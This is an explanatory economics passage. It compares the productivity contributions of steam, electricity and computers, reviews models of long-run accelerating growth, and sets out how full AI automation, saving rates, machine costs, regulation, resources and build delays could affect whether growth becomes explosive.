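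Byrne and colleagues still concluded that the information technology revolution was not over. They thought productivity growth might only be pausing before another rise, and official price indexes probably understated how fast chips were improving. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their paper, pointed out that productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification, at a roughly similar stage, and then sped up again. In 1999, David and Wright had warned that such statistical resemblances are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause.

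### The three technologies compared

The table shows Crafts and Woltjer's figures alongside Crafts's earlier estimates. All are in percentage points a year, and "computers" includes software and communication equipment.

| Technology and period | Capital deepening | TFP | Total | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 (1830–60) |
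| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 | |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | |
| Electricity, US, 1919–29 | 0.07 | 0.30 (with spillovers) | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Electricity, US, 1929–41 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | |
| Computers, US, 1974–95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.69 (1974–90) |
| Computers, US, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1.86 (1996–2000) |
| Computers, US, 2004–12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | |

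Over several decades, these rates add up to large gains in output. On the newer figures, computers raised American output per worker by about 42 percent between 1974 and 2012, and steam raised British output per worker by about 28 percent between 1830 and 1910. Electricity's gain between 1899 and 1941 was only about 8 percent, though Crafts's earlier estimates would make it much larger. None of the three technologies came close to producing explosive growth. To raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, a technology would have to contribute more than four times as much as computers did in their best five years.

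Faster technical progress did not bring proportionally faster growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the price of computing fell at least a hundred times as fast as the price of electricity had, but computing's contribution to growth in the table is at most fifteen times that of electricity, and usually only a few times as large. Computers made up a smaller part of the capital stock than electrical machinery had at the same stage, and they spread less evenly. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electricity era in 1894, when electricity reached 1 percent of horsepower in the median industry, and the computer era in 1971, when computers reached 1 percent of capital in the median industry. Electricity had largely finished spreading through manufacturing by about 1929, while computers were still spreading quickly thirty years into their era.

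They took this as a reason for optimism, and predicted faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The forecast runs until 2050, but American output per hour grew by only a little over 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2012, compared with about 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973.

### Missing spillovers

These accounts are weakest on spillovers, which economists have no agreed way to measure. Crafts tried to find an upper limit for steam's spillovers. TFP in the cotton industry grew by about 2 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, and the industry's output equalled about 10 percent of GDP. Crediting steam with all of that growth adds 0.2 percentage points a year to its contribution. The total is then a little under half a point, still less than computers contributed before 1995.

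National TFP growth also limits how much any technology could have contributed through productivity. Spillovers are already part of national TFP, so attributing them to the right industry doesn't raise the total. British TFP grew by about 0.4 percent a year in 1800–30 and 0.7 percent in 1830–60. Even if steam had caused all of that growth, it could not have contributed more than these rates plus its own capital deepening.

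The limit allows a larger contribution from computers. Kevin Stiroh studied American industries between 1974 and 1991 and found that computer investment had no detectable effect on TFP in the industries that used computers. But in the late 1990s, the contribution to growth from TFP outside the computer industry rose from about 0.5 to 1.1 points a year. If all of that increase came from firms learning to use computers, computing would have contributed about 2.5 points in total. Some of the increase probably came from the economic boom, which made firms use their workers and equipment more fully.

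Two kinds of gain remain hard to include. Crafts notes that nobody had seriously examined whether electricity changed offices as it changed factories. Growth accounting also attributes to each invention only the gains from its own equipment and nearby spillovers, so the growth from computers is counted under computers, even though they need electricity. Growth accounting can't trace the much longer chain of causes needed to measure everything that followed from electrification.

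### Quality-adjusted prices

American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, they record that the price has halved and that the buyer gets twice as much computer. Edquist and Henrekson (2006) point out in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* that no comparable price series exist for steam engines or electric motors. Some of computing's lead might therefore come from better statistics.

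They found that the prices of steam engines and electric motors fell rapidly, but found no convincing evidence that productivity grew unusually fast among the firms that made them. Missing quality adjustments could explain the difference. They still think computers probably improved much faster than either earlier technology.

Crafts tested how much the adjustments matter by using British statistics, which still measured computer prices in the traditional way. Between 1979 and 1994, computer prices fell 7 to 9 percentage points a year faster in the American figures than in the British ones. Removing that difference would lower computing's contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 points, to between 0.5 and 0.6 points a year. That is still well above steam's contribution, but about the same as Crafts's original estimate of 0.56 points for electricity in 1899–1929. Later work has greatly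 reduced the electricity estimate, so computing's contribution would probably still be larger than electricity's without the adjustment.

### What growth would have been without them

Growth accounting credits a technology with all the output from its capital. This overstates what the economy would have lost without the technology, because people would have invested at least some of the money in something else. Without railways, for example, Britain would have had more canals.

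Steady growth can also hide a technology's effect if growth would otherwise have fallen. Britain's labour force grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts argues that in earlier centuries such population pressure would have reduced output per worker. Instead, output per worker rose by 0.78 percent a year. The contribution of the period's new technologies seems modest compared with that growth rate, but larger if output per worker might otherwise have fallen.

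American figures show how much growth from the rest of the economy can change. Bakker and colleagues estimated the contribution of the industries behind four groups of "great inventions" identified by the economist Robert Gordon: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. Together they contributed 0.49 of the 1.29 percentage points of annual TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. From 1974 to 2012, the industries that make computers, software and communication equipment contributed nearly as much, 0.43 of 0.79 points. TFP growth was slower in the second period mainly because the contribution from everything else had fallen from 0.80 points to 0.36.

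Subtracting the computer's contribution leaves American TFP growth of 0.36 percent a year, less than half the actual rate. That figure shows how fast TFP would have grown without computers only if everything else had stayed the same. But the engineers who designed chips would have worked on other problems, and investors would have paid for other machines, perhaps with nearly as much success. Economists don't know what they would have achieved, so they cannot tell how much growth depended on the computer.

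## Growth over thousands of years and the feedback between people and ideas

Growth of 2 percent a year is normal only by the standards of the last two centuries. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population going back a million years. The population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC by these estimates, growth of 0.0045 percent a year. In the 1960s, the population grew by 2 percent a year. Living standards began to rise quickly even later. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which they rose very little, although technology improved and the population became far larger, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

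The rate of economic growth rose several hundredfold over ten thousand years, although in the United States it has hardly changed since 1870, despite new inventions. People who argue that growth could speed up again usually start by explaining why it sped up before.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation depends on the fact that an invention takes the same effort to create however many people use it. Once one farmer has worked out a better way to rotate crops, every other farmer can copy it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

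To turn this into a model, let output be

Y = A × P^b

where A is technology, P is population and b is below one, because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is then A / P^(1−b). Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus: whenever people have more than they need to live on, the population grows until income per person is back at its old level. For A / P^(1−b) to stay constant, we need

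growth of P = (growth of A) / (1−b)

With b at two thirds, a technology that is 1 percent better ends up feeding 3 percent more people. The last step is that inventions depend on the number of inventors, so the growth of A equals c × P, where c measures how inventive each person is. Substituting this into the line above gives

growth of P = c/(1−b) × P

so the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. In Kremer's data, each additional billion people went with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. The last column below applies that figure to the population in each year.

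| Year | Population (millions) | Estimated growth, percent a year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

One number gets the growth rate roughly right across twelve thousand years, until the last row.

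Because ideas cross borders, technological progress in the model depends on the number of people in the whole connected world, so populous countries such as China and India need not have been the richest. Kremer therefore compared regions that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. When Europeans reached the Americas around 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre, followed by the Americas with 0.36 and Australia with 0.03. Tasmania had about as many people per square kilometre as Australia, but its inhabitants lacked even boomerangs and fire-making. The four regions ranked in technology exactly by land area, which would have had a 1 in 24 chance of happening if size made no difference.

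This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density for the Americas.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Kremer's result is one case of a more general equation,

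dX/dt = g X^p

where X is the size of the population or the economy, starting at 1, and g is the initial growth rate. The growth rate at any later time is g X^(p−1). If p is 1, growth is constant. If p is below 1, growth slows down as X gets larger, and if p is above 1, it speeds up. Kremer's simple model has p = 2. Dividing both sides by X^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

X = [1 − (p−1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

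When p is above 1, the bracket reaches zero after 1/((p−1)g) years, and X becomes infinite. With p = 2 and g = 2 percent, this takes 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years.

| Year | X | Growth rate at that moment | X at a steady 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 percent | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4 percent | 1.6 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8 percent | 2.1 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16 percent | 2.4 |
| 49 | 50 | 100 percent | 2.6 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

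Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 50 years. With weaker feedback, X still becomes infinite, but later. When p is 1.55, it takes 91 years.

No real economy can become infinite, so something the equation leaves out must make it fail before that date. In the example, X doubles in the first half of the final year and again in the next three months, which is much less time than children take to grow up and invent things. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, discusses three omissions: the time that investment and invention take, people's changing choices about how much to consume and invest, and limited natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity runs down, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. The date of infinity is therefore an upper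 limit on how long the equation can hold. We can't use the equation to predict what will make it fail, or how large the economy will be when it does.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the actual population fell behind it only from about 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's point that the population growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s. The equation, which describes accelerating growth, therefore gave good forecasts for two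 decades after the acceleration had ended.

### Richer families had fewer children

In the Malthusian model, extra output always leads to population growth. Kremer's fuller version allows this to take time. If b is two thirds and technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population must grow by 3 percent a year to keep incomes flat, and few populations have sustained that. As the growing population produced ideas faster and faster, births could no longer keep up with technology, and income per person began to rise.

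Higher incomes then led people to want fewer children, because time spent raising children costs parents more when wages are high. Better technology also makes education more valuable, which gives parents a reason to have fewer children and spend more on each. Roodman reports that the worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. A larger population still produced more ideas, and those ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to a larger population.

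### Growth that depends on population growth

Even without the Malthusian part, Kremer's simple model fits the twentieth century poorly. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, it should have improved about twice as fast in 1990, when the population was 5.3 billion, as in 1950, when it was 2.5 billion. Instead, TFP growth in the leading economies stayed flat or fell.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a solution in the early 1990s. Let L be the number of researchers, and let existing technology affect how easily they find more:

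dA/dt = c × L × A^φ

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × L / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more researchers than the last. Growth stays constant only if L rises as fast as A^(1−φ), so when the number of researchers grows at rate n,

long-run growth of A = n / (1−φ)

Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Research drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate.

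The answer depends heavily on 1−φ. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing American research effort with TFP growth between 1930 and 2015. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. They estimated 3.1, which means that after TFP doubles, it takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

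Suppose TFP starts growing at 1 percent a year. Research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growth at that rate. If effort grows by only 1 percent a year, in line with a slowly growing population, TFP growth drifts down towards 1/3.1, or 0.32 percent. If effort stops growing altogether, TFP growth falls to 0.24 percent after a century and keeps falling.

On these figures, the steady growth of the past century may have been partly temporary. The American population has grown by much less than 3.1 percent a year, so research effort could keep up with that rate only if the country put a rising fraction of its resources into research, and that fraction can't rise forever.

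Other calculations give quite different numbers. Roodman repeated the one by Bloom and colleagues, adjusting spending for consumer prices instead of wages, and got 4.0. In 1993, Kremer used population history and assumed 2 percent TFP growth alongside 1 percent population growth. The values he found imply that each point of population growth produces two points of technology growth, about six times as much as Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies. Kremer's calculation treats modern growth as a steady state, so it overstates the effect of population growth if growth has depended on moving more and more people into research.

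Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think the semi-endogenous model fits history relatively well. It explains why growth accelerated while higher output still raised population growth, why it did not accelerate in the twentieth century, and why long-run growth has never gone far above the roughly 3 percent a year at which populations can grow. The model does not easily explain why American output per person kept growing at much the same rate while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. A rising share of researchers could explain this, but it would have had to offset the slower population growth almost exactly.

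### Fitting a curve to world output

Roodman fitted the finite-time equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, after adding depreciation and random shocks. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all of its later growth. The preferred estimate of p is 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In half of the simulated paths that start from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047. Other versions of the data gave median dates between 2041 and 2060. Raising or lowering the oldest figures almost threefold, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the date by only three or four years.

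The equation fits poorly in the periods with the best data. World output grew faster than the equation predicts during the nineteenth century, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind the predictions. The equation also fails completely for output per person. When Roodman fitted it to that series alone, the typical simulated path became infinite before 6600 BC.

For most of history, growth in world output was almost entirely growth in population. Few independent estimates of income exist for the period before 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. The output curve is therefore largely Kremer's population curve again, and the date of 2047 has the same weakness as von Foerster's. Roodman doesn't offer it as a literal forecast, but concludes that growth is less stable than it has appeared over the last two centuries, and could speed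 up greatly or collapse. Roodman also points out that steady growth is harder to explain, because models usually produce it only when economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as three periods of constant growth rather than one accelerating curve. The transitions between periods can be sharp or gradual.

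| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model differed from the data by 1.7 percent on average. The best-fitting single curve that reaches infinity at a finite date differed by 10 percent, and it reached infinity in 2004. Each of Hanson's growth modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode followed with a similar jump in growth rate, the world economy would double in about two weeks.

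A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better, and the extrapolation is based on only two transitions. It has also been inaccurate so far, since doubling every 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson attributed such a gap to a slow and still incomplete change from farming to industry. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as earlier ones, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996.

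### How much of the ancient data is guesswork

Most of the population figures in this debate come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses." McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of how an economy was doing, so their figures are poor evidence about that economy. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

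A plausible error in the population estimate for AD 1 is enough to reverse the result. In Kremer's table, population growth accelerated from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slowed down. One database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for that year at 75 percent in either direction.

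Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological evidence and found very little support for a long, smooth acceleration. A single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. Another of Garfinkel's objections is that Kremer's model may no longer produce acceleration when modern data supply one of its key numbers. Putting the estimate of 3.1 into the Malthusian loop makes population growth proportional to

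P^(1 − 3.1s)

where s is land's share of output. If land's share is one third, the exponent is about zero, and growth doesn't speed up at all. At one tenth, which Kremer considers for a version of the model that includes capital, the exponent is 0.69 and growth still accelerates. So even the theoretical case for acceleration depends on how much of ancient output we credit to land.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them doesn't favour a model with several separate jumps. Such a model needs more adjustable numbers, and growth after 1500, where the data are better, rose more gradually than it implies. Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman adds that the equation reaches infinity for any p above 1, so the growth rate need not be proportional to size, as it is in Kremer's model. But he finds it plausible that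 growth accelerated in episodes, which may all be in the past, and doubts that elaborate statistics can get much more out of such bad data than an informal argument can.

Garfinkel is right that the ancient figures can't show that growth accelerated smoothly, but they can't rule it out either. Better figures would help less with predicting future growth than one might expect. If the acceleration was smooth, it probably came from a feedback that falling birth rates have since broken, and if it came in jumps, there have been too few to predict the next one. To restart Kremer's feedback, some research input other than people would have to grow along with output, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace human workers would be such an input.

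## How growth changes when machines replace workers in production

An electric motor made a factory worker more productive, but the factory still needed the worker. An AI system that could do the worker's whole job would add to the supply of labour, and firms could expand that supply by buying more computers and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu think this sets AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies, because labour is the most important input to production and people can't add human workers by reinvesting output, as they can with machines or power stations. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as "labour-like in production, but capital-like in accumulation".

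### Growth when machines do more of the tasks

Economists usually study this with a task model. In the simplest one, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance:

Y = A × X1^a1 × X2^a2 × … × Xn^an

The powers add up to one. At first only people can do the tasks. Once engineers have automated a task, one unit of capital can do what one unit of labour did before. If we add up the powers of all the automated tasks and call the sum a, the formula becomes (apart from a constant) the familiar production function:

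Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

The exponent on capital is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance, so automation can raise it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the consequence for growth:

long-run growth of output per person = (growth of A) / (1−a)

The division reflects the further investment that follows an improvement in technology. The more tasks machines can do, the more slowly the gains from that investment shrink. With TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year throughout, the formula gives:

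| Automated share of tasks | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 percent |
| 0.6 | 3 percent |
| 0.8 | 6 percent |
| 0.9 | 12 percent |
| 0.95 | 24 percent |

Raising capital's share from 0.4 to 0.8 triples growth permanently, but the full effect takes a very long time. Suppose the share jumped to 0.8 overnight without changing that day's output, and machines wore out at 5 percent a year. Growth would rise to 2.8 percent at once but reach only 4 percent after thirty years and 4.6 percent after fifty, because the capital stock has to grow a great deal before the economy gets near its new long-run rate.

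### Why past automation left growth steady

Zeira pointed out that automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution. If so, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both have been rising ever since, yet in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep the share of tasks done by machines constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that this has a limit, because new tasks still draw on the same human abilities, and machines that matched all of those abilities could do the new tasks too.

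Aghion and colleagues offer a different explanation. Zeira's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one, and they assume a lower value, which makes every task essential. With an elasticity of one half, and b for the fraction of tasks that machines can do, output is

Y = A / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

If capital is plentiful, the first term in the bracket is tiny and output is close to A × L/(1−b)². When engineers automate half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks, and output can rise fourfold. If engineers automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2 percent a year, even if A is constant. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost everything, but capital's share of income levels off at around a third because the goods machines make become so cheap.

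In this version, AI could be just the latest stage of a process that has produced 2 percent growth all along. Growth would rise if AI sped up automation. Automating 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year would raise growth to about 6 percent, if investment kept up.

### An economy that needs no workers

When machines can do everything, a is 1 and labour drops out of Zeira's formula:

Y = A × K

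Here A is simply the yearly output from one unit of capital. If people save a fraction s of output and invest it, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, then

growth = s × A − d

Doubling the capital stock raises output by only 23 percent when a, the exponent on capital, is 0.3, but it doubles output when machines replace all workers and a rises to 1. Growth can then continue forever without any improvement in technology.

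Growth need not be fast when machines replace workers. If the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, then A, the annual output per unit of capital, is 1/2.5, or 0.4. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling either the saving rate or A raises growth to 11 percent, and doubling both raises it to 27 percent.

| Growth | Saving needed if capital is worth 2.5 years of output | Years of output that capital may be worth if people save 20 percent |
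|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 20 percent | 2.5 |
| 11 percent | 40 percent | 1.25 |
| 20 percent | 62.5 percent | 0.8 |
| 30 percent | 87.5 percent | 0.57 |

Full automation alone doesn't produce growth of 20 or 30 percent a year. Either people must also save most of what the economy makes, or a typical machine must produce its own value in seven to ten months instead of two and a half years.

Machines might also keep improving. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so as A rises, each generation of machines multiplies faster than the last. If A rises by 1.2 percent a year in this economy, output growth starts at 4.2 percent and reaches about 11 percent after fifty years and 23 percent after a hundred. The growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite at every date, so this is not explosive growth in the theoretical sense. Explosive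 growth would also require feedback from output to research.

Trammell and Korinek find that growth can speed up well before machines do everything. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to rise above one, at which point a shortage of workers no longer holds back output. Most estimates put this elasticity at or below one today. Trammell and Korinek also describe a narrower case in which machines can build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still need workers. If capital grew by 11 percent a year and had an exponent of 0.4 in the production function for consumer goods, consumption would grow by 4.4 percent a year.

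### What an artificial worker would cost

The figure of 2.5 years of output is for today's machines, most of which need people to run them. A machine that replaced a worker cheaply would produce output worth its price much sooner, so the growth rate after full automation depends heavily on the price of such machines.

Firms would buy such machines even at a high price. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, replacing workers becomes profitable once the capital stock per worker exceeds the machine's price times a/(1−a). The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or roughly $424,000 per worker. With a at 0.3, a machine that could do everything a worker does would be profitable at any price below about $990,000, if it lasted as long as other capital. Economic growth raises wages, which raises this limit. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will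 eventually become profitable if anyone can build such machines, even if they never get cheaper.

Growth of 30 percent a year needs a much lower price. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with no improvement in technology, an artificial worker could cost at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the saving rate. At 20 percent saving, that is about $15,000. They also estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, using the price of AI chips and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. So the condition is only just met, and small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal. If computers and other capital lost about 30 percent of their value each year, people would have to save 40 percent of output. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which Carlsmith considers possible, people would have to save everything.

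Falling prices could soon make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the cost of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. They also expect AI to eventually need less computation than the brain, because evolution probably didn't find the most efficient design.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate leaves out robots, though they note that an industrial spot-welding system costs around $100,000. If every artificial worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000, and by their formula people would have to save 83 percent of output. Many jobs don't require a robot body, and mass production would make robots cheaper. Still, cheap artificial office workers would not be enough for 30 percent growth if artificial builders and nurses remained expensive.

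### How much people would save

The best-known numerical scenarios come from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can do. Their model resembles that of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, but in theirs households choose how much to save.

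In the business-as-usual scenario, engineers automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. Two other scenarios assume full automation, one within twenty years and the other within five, and growth in both ends at 18 percent a year. In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large fraction of tasks, but many hard-to-automate tasks remain. Labour stops being scarce for a time, and wages collapse. Around the ninth year, the economy has built enough machines for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to recover.

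The 18 percent comes from a short formula:

growth = (A − d − impatience) / reluctance

In the calibration, a unit of capital produces half its own value each year and loses 10 percent to wear, for a net return of 40 percent. Households' impatience, the rate at which they discount the future, is 4 percent a year. Their reluctance to consume less now in order to consume more later is set at 2. Growth is therefore (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04)/2 = 18 percent a year.

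For the economy to grow 18 percent, households have to save 56 percent of output (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18). If they saved 20 percent, the same economy wouldn't grow at all, because their saving would only replace worn-out machines (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0). Setting reluctance at 3 instead of 2 lowers growth to 12 percent and saving to 44 percent. The 18 percent figure therefore depends mostly on a prediction of how much households would save at returns far above any that ordinary savers have experienced.

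This result doesn't require full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth is about twice the yearly rate at which engineers learn to automate the remaining tasks, until that rate reaches 9 percent. Above 9 percent, the economy can't build machines quickly enough to take over every task that engineers know how to automate, and growth stays at 18 percent.

A high return makes saving more attractive, but people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek can't say in general which effect is stronger. They add that automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger fraction of what they earn.

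Edhan and Hellman show that during the transition, rapid automation can reduce the saving that funds it, because automation sometimes lowers wages and workers who earn less save less. They use the term "breakaway" for the point at which saving from machine income alone can fund upkeep and further automation.

Suppose machine owners receive 30 percent of all income and save 30 percent of what they receive, so their saving equals 9 percent of output. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and depreciates at 5 percent a year, replacing worn-out machines takes 12.5 percent of output, and workers' saving has to cover the difference. Once owners receive more than about 42 percent of income, they can pay for replacement themselves and start to pay for expansion. After full automation, they receive all income and save 30 percent of it, so output grows 7 percent a year.

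### Regulation

Governments could prevent fast growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu mention limits on large training runs, rules that require human supervision in hospitals and courts, and copyright laws that keep data from developers. AI currently depends on large data centres, which are hard to hide from regulators.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider regulation unlikely to block explosive growth. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a system of a given ability, so enforcing a limit would take more and more surveillance. Governments would also worry that rivals might gain a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls to work something like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and hasn't stopped weapons from spreading. They also cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got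 machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s, and by the 1840s the government had repealed the bans.

England's failure is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether governments can slow the use of a technology at home. Rules that protected enough human jobs for a few decades could prevent explosive growth without preventing automation. If automation raises output tenfold in ten years, growth averages 26 percent a year, but if the same increase takes forty years, growth averages only 6 percent.

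In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that governments cap resource use. They argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because economic activity is hard to separate from the use of energy and materials. Efficiency gains might not help much, since people often respond to them by producing and consuming more. Such caps could limit growth long before natural resources ran out.

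### Energy and land

Energy use is far from its physical limits. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu, using more cautious figures, estimate that energy use could grow a thousandfold. They also estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

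At 30 percent growth a year, an economy would quickly reach limits that are now far off. If energy use and built-up land grew in proportion to output, energy use would rise a thousandfold in 26 years, and built-up land would cover all habitable land in 16. Economies could use both more efficiently, for example by building upwards. These limits would probably still allow a decade or two of explosive growth, which is all that Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires, but not a century.

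Resources can also slow growth before they run out. Suppose machines have replaced workers completely, but output still depends on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A K^(1−w) W^w

where W is land and w is its share of income. Land now has the role that labour had in Zeira's model, so long-run growth is the growth of A divided by w. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5 percent. At 5 percent, TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year produces long-run output growth of 24 percent, more than ten times the rate before automation. If A doesn't grow at all, growth eventually stops, as it does when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource with a 10 percent share to their model.

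The 24 percent figure is a poor guide to growth this century. An economy that starts with a 20 percent saving rate and capital worth 2.5 years of output would grow at 4 percent a year at first, 8.6 percent after fifty years and 13.5 percent after a hundred. Resources' share of income may also not stay low. If machines become abundant but cannot easily replace energy or minerals, those resources will become more expensive and take a larger share. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could eventually slow growth, but they expect a long period of acceleration first.

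### The time needed to build machines

Sunlight is of little use without solar panels and power lines, which take time to build. In *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues more generally that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else will hold it back.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and occasionally reached about 15 percent, so 30 percent would be only twice the rate a large economy has already achieved. AI could also help plan and carry out the construction. They modelled delays in investment and found that the delays lowered growth only slightly.

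The comparison with China is weaker than it looks, because China could import machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed. The whole world can't do that. Delays also do more damage when growth is fast. If every machine takes T years to build and buyers pay at the start, the formula for a fully automated economy becomes

growth = s × A × e^(−growth × T) − d

With s × A at 0.08 and 5 percent depreciation, a two-year delay lowers growth from 3 to 2.6 percent. With s × A at 0.35, the same delay lowers it from 30 to 19 percent, because the machines delivered now were ordered when the economy was much smaller. A five-year delay lowers it to 13 percent. Growth would still be far above any historical rate for the world economy, but explosive growth would require builders to finish factories and power stations much faster than they usually do now.

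### Estimates of how likely explosive growth is

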